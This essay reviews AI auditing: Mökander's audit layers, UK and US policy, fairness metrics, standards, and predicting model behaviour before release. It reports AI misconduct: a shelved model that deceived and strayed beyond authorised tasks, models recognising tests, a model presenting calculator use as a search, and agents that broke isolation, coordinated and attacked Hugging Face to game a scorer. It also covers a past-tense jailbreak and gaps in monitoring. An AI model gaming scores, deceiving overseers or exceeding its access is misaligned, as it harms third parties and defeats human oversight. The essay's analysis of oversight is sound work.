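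Access doesn't give the institute control over a release, either. In an exchange recorded in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed the institute had tested both. Releasing a model after such a finding isn't necessarily reckless, because the developer can fix the weakness or judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the developer makes that judgement alone.

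Pressure for stronger powers grew during 2026. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists ten gaps in British policy, including no statutory powers over model access, no independent verification of developers' safety claims and no power to halt deployment. The MPs also point out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when public and company assessments of a model differ.

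The government has not committed itself. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in September about new money for security and better safeguards at the institute, but announced no power to compel access. In a letter to the committee's chair later that month, Narayan (2026) promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

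A compromise that fits Mökander's scheme quite well would give a separate regulator the power to demand access and stop a release, and leave the testing to the AI Security Institute. The institute would stay a technical body, and companies would know that refusing to cooperate had consequences. The 2024 paper left such a regulator for later, but the case for waiting looks weaker after the events of 2026.

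American policy has moved more towards disclosure than compulsory audits. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits of the largest developers, but the governor vetoed it. The state's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any. At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 covers advanced AI and security. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) lists a fellow's project to strengthen the order with independent assessment and published criteria for trusted partners. This proposal is not yet government policy.

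### OpenAI's dismissals and its shelved model

An outside evaluator usually depends on the company's employees to explain what it is looking at. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how fragile that working relationship can be. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

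The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. One reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

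The public record doesn't settle who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can mishandle them even when talking to an approved evaluator. But OpenAI wrote the rules on what its staff could tell METR, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty. Even if it acted fairly, other employees now have reason to be cautious with evaluators, and METR can't know what they choose not to mention. An audit contract could reduce the problem by naming the staff who may speak freely and the information they may share. Legal protection would be firmer because the company couldn't rewrite it. The British committee counts weak protection for whistleblowers among its ten gaps. Its inquiry opened days after the dismissals with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who said they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade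 Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

OpenAI's own checks had produced a more reassuring result a few weeks earlier, when the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The reported faults included deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

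OpenAI held the model back even though it had a product ready and strong competitors, which shows that internal checks can withstand commercial pressure. The tests may also count as an internal audit in Mökander's sense, depending on whom the testers answered to and when the company set its threshold.

External audits are still necessary after this episode. Outsiders can see that a launch was cancelled, but they can't tell when one went ahead because somebody relaxed a threshold. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An external auditor with the right access could have checked whether it passed the same tests its predecessor failed, and whether the standard had changed.

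## What audits can measure and which risks they miss

Even an auditor with full access and no ties to the company has to turn words such as "fair" and "truthful" into something measurable. The chosen metrics may not measure what they are supposed to, a problem known as construct validity. Mökander counts this as the first limit of his blueprint, and the lack of standard metrics was also one of AstraZeneca's problems.

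### Fair by one measure, unfair by another

A language model learns statistical regularities in text, which do not inherently favour the real world over an equally coherent alternative. *Auditing large language models* therefore uses truthfulness as its main example of a concept that is hard to measure. A benchmark (a standardised test for models) may also measure something other than its name suggests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that models can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions, which inflates their scores.

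Mökander and his co-authors reply that courts settle disputes about truth every day without waiting for philosophers to agree on what truth is, and that auditors can likewise start with imperfect definitions and improve them. The comparison is limited because auditors of language models lack a court's authority to choose a definition and bind both sides to it.

The verdict of a fairness audit can depend on which definition of fairness the auditor uses. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants for a job, with 50 qualified in A and 20 in B, and a tool selects all the qualified applicants and no one else. It selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a ratio of 0.4. Since 1978, American regulators have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination in hiring. An auditor who applies this "four-fifths rule" would flag the tool, but one who checks whether qualified applicants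 have the same chance of selection in both groups would give it a perfect score.

This conflict doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let t be the share of qualified people a tool selects, and f the share of unqualified people it selects. In a group where a fraction q is qualified, the selection rate is qt + (1 − q)f. If t and f are the same for both groups, and the qualified fractions are a and b, the gap between the two selection rates is (a − b)(t − f). In the example, the gap is 0.3 × 1. When a and b differ, the gap is zero only if t equals f, in which case the tool can't distinguish qualified people from unqualified ones.

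The firm could still get its ratio up to 0.8:

| What the firm does | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects exactly the qualified | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.4 | No errors |
| Adds 20 unqualified people from B | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.8 | 20 unqualified people get through |
| Drops half of the qualified people in A | 25 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.8 | 25 qualified people lose out |
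| Discourages 50 unqualified people in B from applying | 50 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 0.8 | The same people get through as before |

In the last row, the firm passes without changing whom it selects. This illustrates Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Auditing large language models* also cites this law.

The low ratio may still be a useful warning, because the firm also has to measure who is "qualified". If it uses managers' past ratings, and those managers underrated people in group B, the tool reproduces their prejudice. New York's Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate ratios of this kind but sets no pass mark, so it doesn't settle whether a low ratio means the tool is unfair.

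### What the standards certify

An agreed standard could settle such questions in advance, but the main international standards available in late 2026 mostly concern organisations. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, specifies how an organisation should set up and run a management system for AI, including its policies, responsibilities and handling of risk. Organisations can have their management systems certified against it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that carry out these audits and certifications. Other guidance, such as the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, does not lead to a certificate.

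These standards fit Mökander's governance audit fairly well but hardly fit his model audit. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't certify that any particular model is safe, set a minimum score for truthfulness or specify which definition of fairness to use. The firm in the example could hold a certificate whichever definition it used, and applicants couldn't tell from the certificate which it had chosen. ISO/IEC 42006 makes it more likely that the certifier is competent, but even a competent certifier checks the management system, not the hiring decisions.

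Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, doubt that more fixed standards would help. Standard-setters usually write their rules before a system exists, and the system then changes. Within about a year of its launch, ChatGPT had a new underlying model and could handle images. Fixed tests can also leak. OpenAI had undisclosed access to many of the questions and answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by the research group Epoch AI. Manheim and colleagues argue that such access can invalidate a benchmark even if the company never trains a model on the answers.

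They propose a permanent board to maintain standards for how auditors work, not for the AI systems themselves. They point to independent bodies that do this in aviation, nuclear energy, accounting and pharmaceuticals. Auditors would examine how a company builds its models as well as the finished models, partly because tampering with training data can leave no visible trace in them. The board would also try to improve the industry's safety culture, and would let auditors use judgement instead of following a fixed checklist.

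Manheim and colleagues make a strong case against static standards, but a standard that keeps changing has drawbacks too. Mökander's definition of an audit requires a baseline set in advance, and customers can't easily compare two certificates if the board changed the rules in between. Dated versions of each standard would solve most of this. Keeping the industry from capturing the board is harder, and Manheim and colleagues see that danger in other regulated fields.

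### Unforeseen capabilities and unforeseen interactions

Standards go out of date partly because of emergent risks, which nobody could foresee from a system's design. Some arise when a model turns out to have an ability that its developers didn't expect, since they can predict its general performance better than its performance on a given task. Others arise when the model stays the same but something around it changes. Manheim and colleagues give the example of a model that can write programs and poses no risk of bioterrorism until somebody releases better software for biological design.

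More thorough testing could, at least in principle, reveal a hidden ability before release, but no amount of testing could reveal how a model will interact with software that doesn't exist yet. Those future interactions are therefore the better reason for continuous auditing. The claim that some models go on learning after release is a weaker reason, since *Auditing large language models* concedes in a footnote that a model stops learning once its developer has frozen it.

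Mökander and his co-authors want tests before release, including trials in "sandboxes" that imitate real conditions. They conclude that such tests are insufficient because real conditions differ from test conditions in unforeseen ways, and because a product and its users change each other over time. After release, an auditor could review outputs periodically, or use a program that monitors them constantly and raises an alarm when they leave a preset range.

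Somebody has to choose that range, so continuous auditing has its own problem of construct validity. Many companies already monitor their products by tracking clicks, response times and completed tasks. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that these figures show whether a product meets the company's goals but not, for instance, whether it helps users verify its answers.

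### How well tests before release predict behaviour

Bengio and colleagues find an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they behave in use. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Testers also can't think of every way to misuse a model, and other researchers got past models' safety training just by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

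In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) have since measured how well tests predict behaviour. They started with real conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted the misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the counts with what the new model did after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

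For comparison, the researchers used a more common test, made up of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They looked at types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. For these types, the common test correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the simulation did so 92% of the time.

Forecasting rates proved harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Its worst forecast was for how often the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. This happened 21 times as often as predicted. The method also misses rare events. A simulation of a million conversations is unlikely to contain a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

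Ordinary tests may predict so badly partly because models can recognise them. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. The simulated conversations looked much more like real ones.

These results support Mökander's view that auditing must continue after release, but they also suggest a way to improve his model audit. When Williams and colleagues repeated their method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. The access that Mökander's blueprint gives the model auditor would be more useful if it also included recent conversations with the previous model, with users' identities removed.

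### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An earlier article in The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the aim as stealing solutions to the test. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

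The agents gained nothing by it. Many of them were trying to get around a check that the scorer didn't include, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains. The episode is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, in which the agents pursued the score well beyond the limits of the task.

Two of Mökander's three layers of auditing would have come too late or not at all. An application audit needs a product, which didn't exist here, and a model audit takes place before release, but a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release carried out most of the attack. The harm also came out of a test for dangerous capabilities, which a model auditor might well run. OpenAI had deliberately used weaker safeguards than its customers get, to see what the models could do. It later found that its normal ChatGPT set-up could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less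 likely, so an audit of the finished product might have been reassuring.

A governance audit could have found two weaknesses that OpenAI describes. Mökander and his co-authors foresaw part of the need for such an audit in 2023, when they wrote that governance auditors should examine the safeguards around high-risk projects that a developer may prefer not to discuss publicly. The first weakness was a gap in monitoring. OpenAI used programs to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. An auditor with a list of tests and a list of monitors could have noticed the gap. The second weakness was in how staff passed on warnings. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know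 about the board.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An auditor would have been unlikely to find the previously unknown software flaws that the agents exploited, or to predict that so many isolated agents would start to cooperate. The risk was emergent in both senses, and it appeared inside the laboratory.

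A governance audit could plausibly have limited the damage, but only if it happened at the right time. The July incident suggests that continuous monitoring, which Mökander's blueprint leaves to the application audit, should begin when a developer first runs a powerful model internally. OpenAI's new rules are specific enough for an auditor to check. The company now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

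An outside warning isn't enough by itself. METR examined the agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI used internally in February and March 2026. It judged that they could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", but not ones that could withstand a serious effort to shut them down, according to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. OpenAI still ran the July tests without those monitors.

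METR's August investigation can't show how well a governance audit would have worked, because it examined the agents' behaviour. OpenAI set the period it covered, and it excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's response. The evidence about missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that its concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

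Soon after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to conduct or review the most serious investigations, according to The Decoder. METR knows of dozens more cases across the major AI companies. Incident logs would help governance auditors compare a company's procedures with what happened during incidents.

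### Harms outside an audit's reach

Some harms would remain even if every metric were valid and every safeguard worked. *Auditing large language models* mentions translators and copywriters, who may lose their jobs because a model does what its developer promised. Mökander and his co-authors reject building less capable models, since society would lose too many benefits. They think the problem is how fast the change happens and who receives the gains, and they leave both to social and political reform. An auditor could count the jobs that disappear after a company adopts a tool, but has no standard for how many are too many. Who should have access to a powerful model, and for what purposes, is also a political choice.

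Other harms happen before there is a model to audit, so a system could pass every audit of its behaviour even if building it caused them. In *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (2024), Thomas, Roberts, Mökander and colleagues argue that assurance has concentrated on harm to individuals from finished systems and neglected the supply chain. AI chips need cobalt, and over 70% of the world's cobalt mining takes place in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where an estimated 40,000 children work in the mines. Companies outsource data labelling to low-income countries such as Kenya. Training uses large amounts of energy, and developers have collected personal data and copyrighted work without permission.

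Thomas and colleagues accept that laptops and search engines have many of the same problems as AI, and take this as a reason to adapt methods that other industries already use. They consider impact assessments before a project starts, sustainability reports and audits, investment that takes social and environmental effects into account, and third-party certification. They also hope that ISO/IEC 42001 can help. ISO designed its management standards to work together, so a company could connect its management system for AI with those for environmental protection and workers' safety.

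They acknowledge that these methods have worked poorly so far. Most are voluntary, and investors usually consider social and environmental harm only where it affects profits. There is no agreed way to measure AI's carbon footprint, which is again a problem of construct validity. Reducing one harm can also worsen another. A company that switches to renewable energy may need more lithium-ion batteries, and so more cobalt. Even a willing company may struggle to identify its suppliers. Intel took over four years to understand its supply chain, which had more than 19,000 suppliers in 100 countries.

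Thomas and colleagues therefore want governments to provide incentives and enforcement, and to fund independent monitoring like the European Environment Agency's. They also recommend support for journalists and local organisations, who can report on a mine or a data-labelling office without an invitation from the company that benefits from it. These proposals go well beyond the collaborative audits in Mökander's 2023 blueprint. They are probably the right direction for harms that happen several suppliers away from the developer, where the developer may not know what an auditor should look for.
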